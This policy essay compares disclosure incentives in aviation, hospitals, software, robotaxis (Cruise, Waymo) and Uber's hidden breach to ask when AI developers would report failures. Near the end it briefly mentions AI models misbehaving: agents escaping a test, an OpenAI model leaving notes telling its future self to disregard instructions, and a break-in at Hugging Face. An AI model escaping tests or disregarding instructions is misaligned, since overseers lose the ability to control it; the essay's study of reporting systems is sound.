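The pilots' actions did matter. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave airlines a procedure to follow if the software misfired, which included cutting power to the motor pushing the nose down. According to Fortune (2020), Ethiopian Airlines added the procedure to its manuals, and a senior pilot emailed crews about it within two days. The crew that crashed followed an important part of the procedure but also did several things that puzzled investigators. Former investigators told Fortune that understanding the crew's actions would help show whether Boeing's warnings had been adequate.

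The claim that American pilots would have done better is harder to defend, because no American crew faced the same emergency with passengers on board. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same plane and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Lau (2025), in *Boeing 737 Max Crashes and Lessons Learned*, agrees that pilots' skills have declined but describes the decline as a worldwide problem that began decades before the crashes. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed failures by Boeing, the airline's maintenance staff and the crew.

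The case shows how blame can shift between organisations that share a failure. It can't show how often foreigners get more than their share of blame, because it is a single episode and some of the people who blamed the pilots had money at stake. If an American company's model made a dangerous error in an Indonesian hospital, the company could plausibly say the hospital had misused it. The hospital might then hesitate to report the error, even if the main fault was in the model.

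### Hospitals that find more because they look more

The opposite pattern appears in a Medicare programme that applies the same formula to every hospital. Since the 2015 financial year, Medicare has cut payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for infections and certain other harms patients suffer in hospital. Among the 3,284 hospitals in the programme's first year, Medicare penalised 62% of those with the most intensive teaching programmes and 17% of those that did no teaching (Rajaram and colleagues, 2015).

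They also gave each hospital a quality score from 0 to 8, based on its accreditations, its number of patients and the advanced services it offered. Medicare penalised 37 of the 55 hospitals with the top score and 53 of the 422 with the bottom score. Yet the higher-scoring hospitals did better on nine of ten other published measures of care.

One possible reason is that good hospitals take harder cases, and the formula may not fully adjust for that. Another is surveillance bias, since good hospitals may search harder for their own failures.

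In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested for this bias using blood clots in the veins, a common danger after surgery. Some clots cause few symptoms, so a hospital may miss them unless it scans. The researchers examined the records of 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. For every 1,000 patients, the group that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

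Hospitals with better facilities and more accreditations also gave the recommended treatment to prevent clots slightly more often, 95.5% of the time against 93.3% at hospitals that ranked lowest on those measures. But they recorded more clots, 6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8.

The number of clots found per 100 scans fell from 16 in the group of hospitals that scanned least to 8 in the group that scanned most. If some hospitals scanned more because more of their patients had clots, this number should have stayed roughly constant. The fall is what we would expect if the hospitals that scanned most also scanned patients with milder symptoms or none. Bilimoria and colleagues had adjusted for patients' risks using insurance claims. A follow-up with more detailed clinical records, *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014),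 gave the same result and found that no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

A hospital can sometimes avoid blame for a patient's blood clot by scanning early, because the official measure excludes clots that the hospital documents as present on arrival. Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied 10,498 surgical patients at one Los Angeles hospital who had a scan within 48 hours of arriving, in *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*. Official records counted clots in 196 of them against the hospital, but the early scans showed that 21% of those 196 already had one when they were scanned. A small lab that builds on someone else's open-weight model could protect itself similarly by testing the model for flaws before changing it.

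Medicare changed its formula in 2018 and 2019, partly because of criticism like Rajaram's. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,117 hospitals for the 2020 financial year. Medicare still penalised 56% of the most intensive teaching hospitals and 22% of non-teaching hospitals. Hospitals with the best-known accreditation were no longer more likely than others to receive a penalty.

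Medicare also penalised 33% of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, compared with 22% of other hospitals. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review of such programmes, describes a larger gap in Medicare's separate penalties for readmissions, which affected 61% of hospitals that served mostly minority patients and 32% of others. The same kind of system can therefore penalise both prestigious hospitals and safety-net hospitals more than other hospitals.

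Surveillance bias could affect AI developers greatly. Suppose two labs' agents each misbehave 100 times in a month. One lab monitors 60% of its agents' activity and the other monitors 10%, and both publish everything they find. The first lab reports about 60 failures and the second about 10, so a careless reader will think the first is six times as dangerous. Monitoring is expensive, so this penalty falls mostly on rich developers, or on any small lab that is unusually conscientious.

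### When a good reputation makes things worse

*The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that, in American recalls from 1975 to 1999, car makers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty. The study tested whether a good reputation protects a company, because customers treat a failure as an exception, or hurts it, because they expected better. The penalty was smaller for companies whose cars had few close substitutes and for those with a specialised range.

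AI companies may be more exposed to this effect than car makers. A business that pays for a model through a programming interface can often switch to a competitor's model within days, whereas a car owner has to sell the car first. If close substitutes make the penalty worse, a developer with a reputation for safety has a lot to lose by admitting a failure.

However, a later study, *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018), found that a product's reputation and its maker's reputation can have contrasting effects. Customers may likewise view Anthropic differently from a particular Claude model, so a study of AI developers would need to measure both reputations.

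The recall results also don't isolate the penalty for disclosure, because customers learn from a recall both that a car has a defect and that the manufacturer is fixing it. Car makers are legally required to recall cars with safety defects, so the comparison was mostly between companies that had little choice about disclosing the defects.

### Which pattern fits AI developers?

The table compares the evidence on whether the groups had really suffered the same failure and how the failure came to light, because both matter for AI.

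| Case | Who lost more | Were the failures comparable? | How the failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| American surgeons | Women | Yes, closely matched | The referring doctor could learn of the death without an admission |
| British doctors | Ethnic minority and foreign-trained doctors | Unknown | Employers referred them |
| Software vendors | Small vendors | Partly, since the study considered severity | The vendor or an outsider announced it |
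| 737 MAX crashes | Indonesian and Ethiopian pilots, in early accounts | No American crew to compare | The crashes were public |
| American hospitals | Teaching and safety-net hospitals | No, since some look harder and patients differ | Hospitals' own records and claims |
| Car makers | Those with good reputations | Partly | The manufacturer recalled the cars |

The two patterns are compatible because a reputation reflects both how good people think a company is and how much experience that opinion rests on. Suppose a customer estimates each lab's failure rate by dividing its failures by its tasks. An established lab has failed at 2 of 100 tasks, and a little-known lab has failed at 1 of 10. A third lab is new but highly respected, so the customer counts its reputation as 10 tasks with 0.2 failures. Each lab then fails once more.

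| Lab | Estimate before | Estimate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Little-known | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| New but respected | 2% | 11% | 9 points |

The respected newcomer's standing falls slightly further than the little-known lab's, as Rhee and Haunschild's results would suggest. But if the customer drops any supplier with an estimated failure rate above 15%, only the little-known lab loses the contract. The established lab hardly suffers, which resembles what Sarsons found among doctors who had long worked with a surgeon.

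A perfectly fair customer should react more strongly to a failure by a lab they hardly know, so unequal punishment doesn't require prejudice. Prejudice could add to the effect, and the doctors Sarsons studied do seem to have treated male and female surgeons more differently than the evidence justified. She shows that their behaviour would be rational only if their beliefs about the two groups didn't match the surgeons' records.

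I therefore expect customers to treat small labs roughly as doctors treated female surgeons, especially when deciding whether to try a lab for the first time. Regulators and critics may behave more like the car buyers, because they judge a company partly by its promises, as California did in its suit against OpenAI. Regulators also have more reason to pursue a company with hundreds of millions of users. A frontier incumbent could then lose more in court than a small lab but keep more of its customers.

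The most suggestive comparisons for Chinese labs are the spillover between female surgeons and the early blame placed on the 737 MAX pilots. In both cases, people drew conclusions about a whole group from a few failures. But both concern individuals, as do the studies of patients' reviews and of British doctors. A company can hire lawyers, publish a technical explanation, or sell to customers in another country, none of which is easy for a surgeon who has lost one doctor's trust. The studies of companies are a better guide, but they disagree about who is punished more, since small vendors lost more in software and highly regarded makers lost more in the car industry.

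Only the software research compared losses after a company's own announcement with losses after someone else's, so it is the only work here that bears directly on D.

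## Do people and firms report more when reporting is protected?

In aviation, which has the oldest evidence, people generally report more of their mistakes when they don't expect punishment. Companies promised similar protection have been slower to report. Most of the evidence compares different periods, and something besides the protection had usually changed between them. None of it directly measures what happens when some reporters face larger penalties than others.

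### How a pilot reports a mistake to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

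The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. Its 1975 programme received none in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency couldn't be the one to receive the reports. NASA employed aviation researchers but had no power to punish pilots, so it took over in April 1976.

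FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS):

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of an incident. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names attached.
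3. NASA may contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and adds selected reports to a public database.
5. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record the violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the stamped strip proves that they reported within 10 days.

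The pilot gets this waiver only if the violation was accidental and involved no crime, no accident and no doubt about the pilot's competence. Pilots don't qualify if the FAA found them guilty of another violation in the previous five years. NASA doesn't let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time, to avoid conflicts of interest. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

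A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA faces almost no disclosure penalty (D), because the FAA never sees the report. The pilot also loses less if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, because it waives the suspension. Suppose a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and there is a 10% chance that a witness tells the FAA. Spending an hour on the form then saves the pilot $2,000 on average. The saving shrinks as discovery becomes less likely, so the waiver gives pilots little reason to report a mistake that nobody saw.

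Pilots seem to report such mistakes anyway. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites an estimate that only about 3% of the 5,500 reports a year concerned matters in which the FAA was pursuing enforcement. Pilots may still have filed some of the other 97% as insurance. The head of the FAA complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

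NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

### What happened when the FAA changed the protection

The FAA's history is more useful than a simple count of reports because the agency has both withdrawn and weakened protection for people who report. In 1968 it began collecting reports of near misses between aircraft and promised immunity to those involved. It withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the programme, according to industry testimony that Eisenbraun cites. Near misses themselves are very unlikely to have fallen that sharply at the same time, so pilots had probably become less willing to report them.

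Lost immunity may not have been the only reason reporting fell. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated the data or left some of it out. The witnesses represented business aircraft operators and air traffic controllers, who wanted to keep immunity. Eisenbraun gives no figures for the fall.

The same witnesses said that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. AOPA says the FAA's programme had received none, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise, so the figure may refer to a different starting period. It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to immunity. Eisenbraun traces the FAA's promise to waive discipline to 1975, before NASA was involved. If pilots ignored that promise until someone else collected the reports, a trusted recipient mattered at least as much as the waiver. But AOPA recalls that the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted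 on stronger immunity, so both the recipient and the immunity may have changed.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years. After protests and a congressional hearing, the FAA kept the waiver but narrowed it. A report now protected only the person who filed it, rather than everyone involved in the incident, and pilots with an earlier violation lost the waiver.

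Eisenbraun thought some pilots might stop reporting, but the system kept growing. It went from more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The narrower waiver was evidently enough to keep reports coming in. The new rule may even have raised the count, because each crew member now needed a separate report. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found another source of growth in 2010, when about 62% of the reports employees filed through airlines' own programmes also appeared in NASA's system.

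### Schemes that also bind the employer

NASA's system protects a pilot from the FAA but not from an angry employer. Other schemes try to do both.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Who promises not to punish honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | NASA | The FAA |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Employees of airlines that join | The airline, the FAA and usually a union | The airline and the FAA |
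| EU Regulation 376/2014 | People who work in aviation | Their employer or a national authority | Employers and national governments |
| Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) | Employees of American railways that join | NASA, then a committee that sees no names | The railway and its regulator |

Under ASAP, an employee reports to a manager at the airline, who passes the report to a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and the employees. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what should change. FAA officials told GAO that without voluntary programmes such as this one, they would miss the information 95% of the time. If that is roughly right, employees are reporting many failures that would otherwise have had little chance of being discovered. However, the 95% figure is an estimate by officials whose agency promotes the programmes.

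The protection can also reach further than its designers intended. In January 2006 a mechanic in Texas died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked their airline's programme to accept the accident, and the committee agreed. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) objected that accepting an accident defeats the programme's purpose, since the authorities investigate every accident anyway and learn little from the report.

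Pilots at American Airlines, Comair, Delta and US Airways left their airlines' reporting programmes between 2006 and 2008. According to the inspector general, they disagreed with the airlines over how to treat people who had reported. Many pilots saw extra training or a simulator test as punishment. The two sides also disputed whether an airline could discipline a pilot for a reported event if it had learned of the same event from another source. By June 2009, all four airlines had restarted their programmes or were doing so. This is good evidence that people stop reporting when they expect punishment, even if it is mild and management doesn't consider it punishment.

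Since November 2015, the European regulation has required people who work in aviation to report certain serious events within 72 hours. Their employers can't punish them for an honest mistake, and governments generally can't take action over an accidental breach that they know about only from the report. Neither protection covers deliberate wrongdoing or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Because the regulation made reporting both safer and compulsory, a rise in reports wouldn't show which change had caused it.

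Denmark's earlier experience has the same problem. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers immunity for reporting their mistakes and made it an offence not to report them. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, found that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase concerned other kinds of event. Danish airspace can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so the controllers must have become more candid. But the law lowered the penalty for disclosure (D) and raised the penalty for concealment (H) on the same day, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

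NASA also runs the American railway scheme. An evaluation for the Federal Railroad Administration found that workers at an early test site in a Union Pacific rail yard moved 31% more cars between incidents after the scheme began, and that there were fewer disciplinary cases. These results measure safety rather than candour, and the site had volunteered, so its managers may have been unusually keen to improve. The large freight railways agreed to join in 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Negotiations then stalled, partly because the companies wanted to keep the right to discipline some of the workers who reported.

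### More candour or more incidents?

A rise in reports can mean that people have become more honest or that more has gone wrong. It can also follow a rise in activity, which probably explains most of the 2023 surge in ASRS reports. NASA called the surge a sign of a healthy safety culture and expected 52% more reports than in 2020, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Reports had fallen from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to the drop in flying during the pandemic. The 2023 total was slightly lower than the 2019 one.

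The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter companies, received fewer reports in 2025. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called this an encouraging sign of effective safety measures, though the foundation planned to check for "Reporting Fatigue". Monthly reports had fallen from 210 in January to 146 in June. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives several possible reasons, including better training, calmer weather and employees losing interest, but the count alone can't show which is right.

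The people who keep the records can also change the totals. After President Reagan fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in near misses as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the database. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report for Congress, describes how the FAA raised its count of near misses for 1984 from 299 to 589. The increase did not reflect any change in how carefully pilots flew or how honestly they reported.

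Better detection can also increase the number of reported errors. Reports of the most serious errors by American air traffic controllers rose from 37 in the 2009 financial year to 55 in 2011. The FAA attributed the increase partly to software that automatically detects when aircraft get too close, but the DOT Office of Inspector General told Congress that the reason was unknown.

Reporters can also move to another scheme. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of reports to NASA's ASRS in the late 1970s, according to figures in Eisenbraun, but only 3% in February 2026. Controllers now have their own confidential programme, so someone who looked only at ASRS could wrongly conclude that they had mostly stopped reporting.

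NASA once tried to solve this problem by phoning randomly chosen pilots and asking what had happened on their flights. Comparing their answers with voluntary reports could show whether a rise in reports came from more candour or more danger. If pilots described the same number of near misses each year while voluntary reports doubled, candour must have increased. GAO judged the survey a successful trial, but the FAA preferred data from flight recorders. A survey of AI engineers could allow the same comparison if they trusted whoever was asking.

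### When the reporter is an airline

AI developers are companies, so the FAA's offer to airlines is a closer comparison than its offer to pilots. In 1990 the FAA told airlines they would pay no fine for a violation they found themselves, reported promptly and fixed to the agency's satisfaction. Fines otherwise ranged from $1,000 to $10,000 per violation.

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) found that only 96 of the 3,031 eligible airlines took part, submitting 292 reports in 19 months. Over the same period, FAA inspectors recorded 1,828 violations at 556 airlines, though some were still under review. Inspectors believed that many airlines reported only the problems the FAA was likely to find anyway. The earlier condition for disclosure, D < p × H, predicts this pattern when the probability of discovery (p) differs between failures.

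Airlines also feared losing customers if their reports became public. Once the FAA held a report, anyone could request it under freedom of information law, and the FAA couldn't guarantee that it would be able to keep the report private. An airline might avoid a $10,000 fine and then lose far more as passengers switched to a competitor. The amnesty removed only one part of D, probably a small part for many airlines.

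However, the FAA had made other mistakes that could explain the poor response, and some airlines may have been confused rather than afraid. The FAA's guidance was still a draft when GAO began its review, and 88% of the inspectors GAO interviewed said it was inadequate for answering airlines' questions about the disclosure scheme and a related scheme for internal safety audits.

A company also can't be certain that the regulator will honour the deal. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can reject a disclosure if it thinks the problem casts doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate, and may shut the company down until the issue is resolved. A shutdown would be expensive for a large airline and might put a small one with no other income out of business.

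### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

The University of Michigan's hospitals adopted a more ambitious policy in the early 2000s. When something went wrong, they investigated, told the patient what they had found and apologised if they were at fault. They offered compensation if the care had been unreasonable, and defended themselves in court if they thought it had been reasonable. Patients could still sue, so the policy didn't depend on legal immunity.

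Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the years before and after the program began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%.

These results suggest that admitting a mistake cost the hospitals less than people had feared. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and there was no comparison group. The hospitals employed their own doctors and insured themselves, so one organisation could decide to apologise and pay. An AI start-up, by contrast, may need its insurer's consent before it admits anything.

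A later evaluation of Massachusetts hospitals did use comparison hospitals, and its results were more modest. Kachalia and other researchers reported in 2018 that a similar policy had improved trends in new claims and legal costs at some of the hospitals. Trends didn't worsen at any of them. Neither study mainly examined whether staff reported more.

The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago measured incident reporting under a policy that combined disclosure and compensation with training and encouragement for staff to report incidents. Lambert and colleagues (2016), in *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents*, found that the number of incident reports nearly doubled while claims halved. Since claims fell, the rise in reports probably reflects greater candour rather than more dangerous care. But the training and encouragement could have made staff more candid without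 changing what they expected to lose by reporting.

Even with legal protection, American hospitals fail to record many cases of harm to patients. Since 2005 federal law has kept much of the information that hospitals collect for outside safety organisations out of court. Yet the health department's inspector general reported in July 2025 that hospitals had failed to record half of the cases in which their care harmed Medicare patients. Its staff had found 299 cases of harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

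When hospital staff didn't record a patient harm event, it was often because they hadn't considered it harm, or because, they said, recording it wasn't standard practice. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions. More legal protection wouldn't lead nurses to report events they don't think need reporting. The inspector general instead recommended common definitions of harm and greater accountability for hospitals. A companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that most of the events hospitals did record were not reported to either.

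Hospitals missed a smaller share of patient harm than in 2012, when the inspector general found that they missed 86%, but staff may not have become much more candid. The 2012 figure counted harm as caught only if it appeared in an incident report, whereas the new one also counts harm as caught if hospitals noticed it through other kinds of monitoring.

### Fewer written records

Companies that fear lawsuits may also avoid writing things down. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that insurers often appoint lawyers to direct the technical investigation. The lawyers want to keep its findings confidential under the rules that protect legal advice, so they often advise investigators not to write a formal report or record how to prevent another attack. They also restrict access to any documents that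 exist.

The lawyers have reason to worry. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give its customers' lawyers a security firm's report on a huge data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had supervised the firm's work.

This is some of the clearest evidence that fear of a penalty makes companies less open, because lawyers avoid written reports so that opponents can't use them. But the evidence comes from interviews, and nobody knows how many reports would have existed without the threat of litigation. A count of disclosures also wouldn't show the effect, because a company can announce a breach on time, as the law requires, and have no written explanation of how it happened.

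### Has anyone measured unequal penalties?

The FAA promised the same amnesty to companies of every size, and nearly all of the 56 disclosures it reviewed came from large airlines. This is weak evidence that small companies are more secretive, because 11 major airlines carried about 95% of passengers and so probably also had most of the violations. GAO didn't calculate disclosures per flight or per violation, which would have been a much better comparison.

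Small airlines are also less likely to join voluntary safety programmes. According to FAA (2022), 16 of the 38 airlines with 15 or fewer aircraft took part in at least one, compared with 48 of the 56 larger airlines. One reason is cost. Officials at smaller airlines told GAO that the equipment for one programme, which collects data from flight recorders, would cost about $12,000 for a new aircraft and up to $35,000 for an older one. GAO found that 11 of 65 smaller airlines had joined that programme, compared with 21 of 25 large ones. It noted that the FAA didn't know why particular airlines stayed out, so we don't know how many feared punishment.

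The four airlines whose pilots left ASAP come closer to a test of unequal penalties. Those pilots thought reporting had become risky at their own airlines, and they stopped, while dozens of other airlines stayed in the program. But the unions decided for everyone, perhaps partly to pressure management. Neither GAO nor the inspector general compared discipline at these airlines with discipline elsewhere.

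In 1979, the FAA unintentionally set up the conditions for a better test, but researchers can't run it because they can't identify the pilots who report. Since then, reporting a mistake has earned a pilot a waiver of the penalty only if the FAA hasn't found that pilot guilty of a violation in the previous five years. If unequal penalties cause silence, pilots with a recent violation should report less often than pilots with clean records after the same mistake. Researchers can't compare the two groups because NASA returns the names, which is also what makes pilots willing to report.

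In 1979 the aviation reporting system's advisory committee warned that narrowing immunity could reduce reporting more among groups that cared more about it. The FAA also says that the motivation to report can "differ considerably" between parts of the aviation community, but neither statement includes a measurement.

### From pilots to AI developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* and other proposals would set up a system like NASA's for AI, but a company's position differs from a pilot's. Most of the penalties a pilot fears come from the FAA and the airline, and both can promise not to impose them. An AI developer's customers, investors and potential plaintiffs have made no such promise. The airlines' fear of losing passengers shows that a regulator's amnesty may do little to reassure a company.

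Removing names also protects pilots better than it would protect AI developers. A pilot whose name is removed from one of 10,000 monthly reports is very hard to identify, but only a few companies could have sent a report that describes hundreds of agents escaping from a test of an unreleased frontier model.

NASA's system also excludes accidents, so an equivalent AI scheme would probably exclude OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It would suit failures like the 27 notes in which an OpenAI model told its future self to disregard instructions, since nobody outside the company was harmed or likely to find out. The evidence from individual reporters is most encouraging for failures of this kind.

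Some of that evidence applies directly to AI developers' employees. An engineer who notices that a model has escaped may fear a manager as much as a pilot does, and protection could make the engineer more willing to speak up. The company would then know about more of its failures, but it would still have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

Finally, a waiver is worth only as much as the penalty it removes. Pilots report to NASA partly because they could otherwise lose their licences. California can't fine AI developers with revenues below $500 million for failing to report an incident, so it has no such fine to waive for them.

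## What does it cost to be caught hiding a failure?

Companies caught hiding a failure have often paid fines that were small relative to the company's size. The heavier losses came when regulators stopped trusting the company, as with the robotaxi company Cruise, or when prosecutors charged the person responsible, as at Uber. These cases help estimate the concealment penalty (H), but they are a poor guide to the discovery probability (p) because they include only cover-ups that were discovered.

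### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

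Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. An engineering director had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials later that day, but Cruise told different people different things.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
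|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and nothing about the dragging |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials | The full 45-second video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| The federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) | The full video, but the dragging didn't play because of technical problems. Cruise sent a copy that day, but left the dragging out of its written reports that day and ten days after the crash |
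| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed. Cruise's staff said they played the full video, perhaps with a poor connection, and the DMV said it saw only part. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging |

The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. GM announced its quarterly results the same day (Fortune, 2024).

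Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The lawyers concluded that the evidence didn't show an intention to mislead regulators. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. On the day the report was released, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that it also left out GM's internal discussions.

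In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, though companies sometimes avoid a trial by admitting to more than they believe they did.

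Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company kept to the agreement for three years. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating and for publishing the investigation. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to the news report *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. A further $112,500 to California's utilities regulator brought the fines to about $2.1 million.

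Cruise lost far more in other ways. Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November 2023, and a month later it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Only part of this loss counts toward H. The DMV suspended the permit partly because it considered the cars unsafe, so Cruise might have lost it even if it had disclosed everything immediately. When GM closed the business, which had been losing huge sums before the crash, it blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. Still, Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, and the permit was worth much more to Cruise than $2.1 million.

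Cruise also had very little chance of keeping the secret, because city officials had watched the video and NHTSA had a copy. With p close to 1, the condition for disclosing, D < p × H, was almost certainly met, yet Cruise still left the dragging out of its reports. Its staff seem to have been too worried about the next day's headlines to compare the penalties, so better incentives might not have changed what they did.

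### Waymo

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes detailed safety data. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, it found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo was penalized despite its openness. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). But it kept its city service, which provides more than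 half a million rides a week, whereas Cruise had to stop all driverless rides in California.

It is tempting to credit Waymo's candour for the difference, but the companies differed in several other ways:

- Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, while the pedestrian in San Francisco suffered severe injuries.
- California could restrict Waymo to city streets because the trouble was on freeways. Cruise's crash happened on a city street, where it did most of its business.
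- Cruise had driven about five million miles before the crash, so regulators had much less evidence that its cars were usually safe.
- Alphabet has been willing to fund Waymo for longer than GM was willing to fund Cruise.

Waymo also has good results to publish, and a company with Cruise's record might have gained little by publishing the same statistics. And Waymo hasn't always been open. In 2022 it sued to stop California from releasing parts of its permit application.

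### Uber's payment to hackers

In October 2016 hackers broke into the ride-hailing company Uber and downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. According to the Ninth Circuit appeal court's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and his staff paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

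The secret lasted more than a year, until Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told Khosrowshahi about the breach but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. A change of management can therefore raise p suddenly, because the new boss has less to lose from an old failure and a good reason to blame it on someone else.

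In 2018, Uber paid $148 million, about 1.3% of its revenue that year, to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Some of this was for poor security, which would have cost Uber money even if it had hidden nothing. The FTC withdrew a settlement it had agreed with Uber and demanded a stricter one. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, partly because its new managers had come forward.

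Prosecutors did charge Sullivan, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect prison, according to Business Law Today (2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case in March 2026, according to the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

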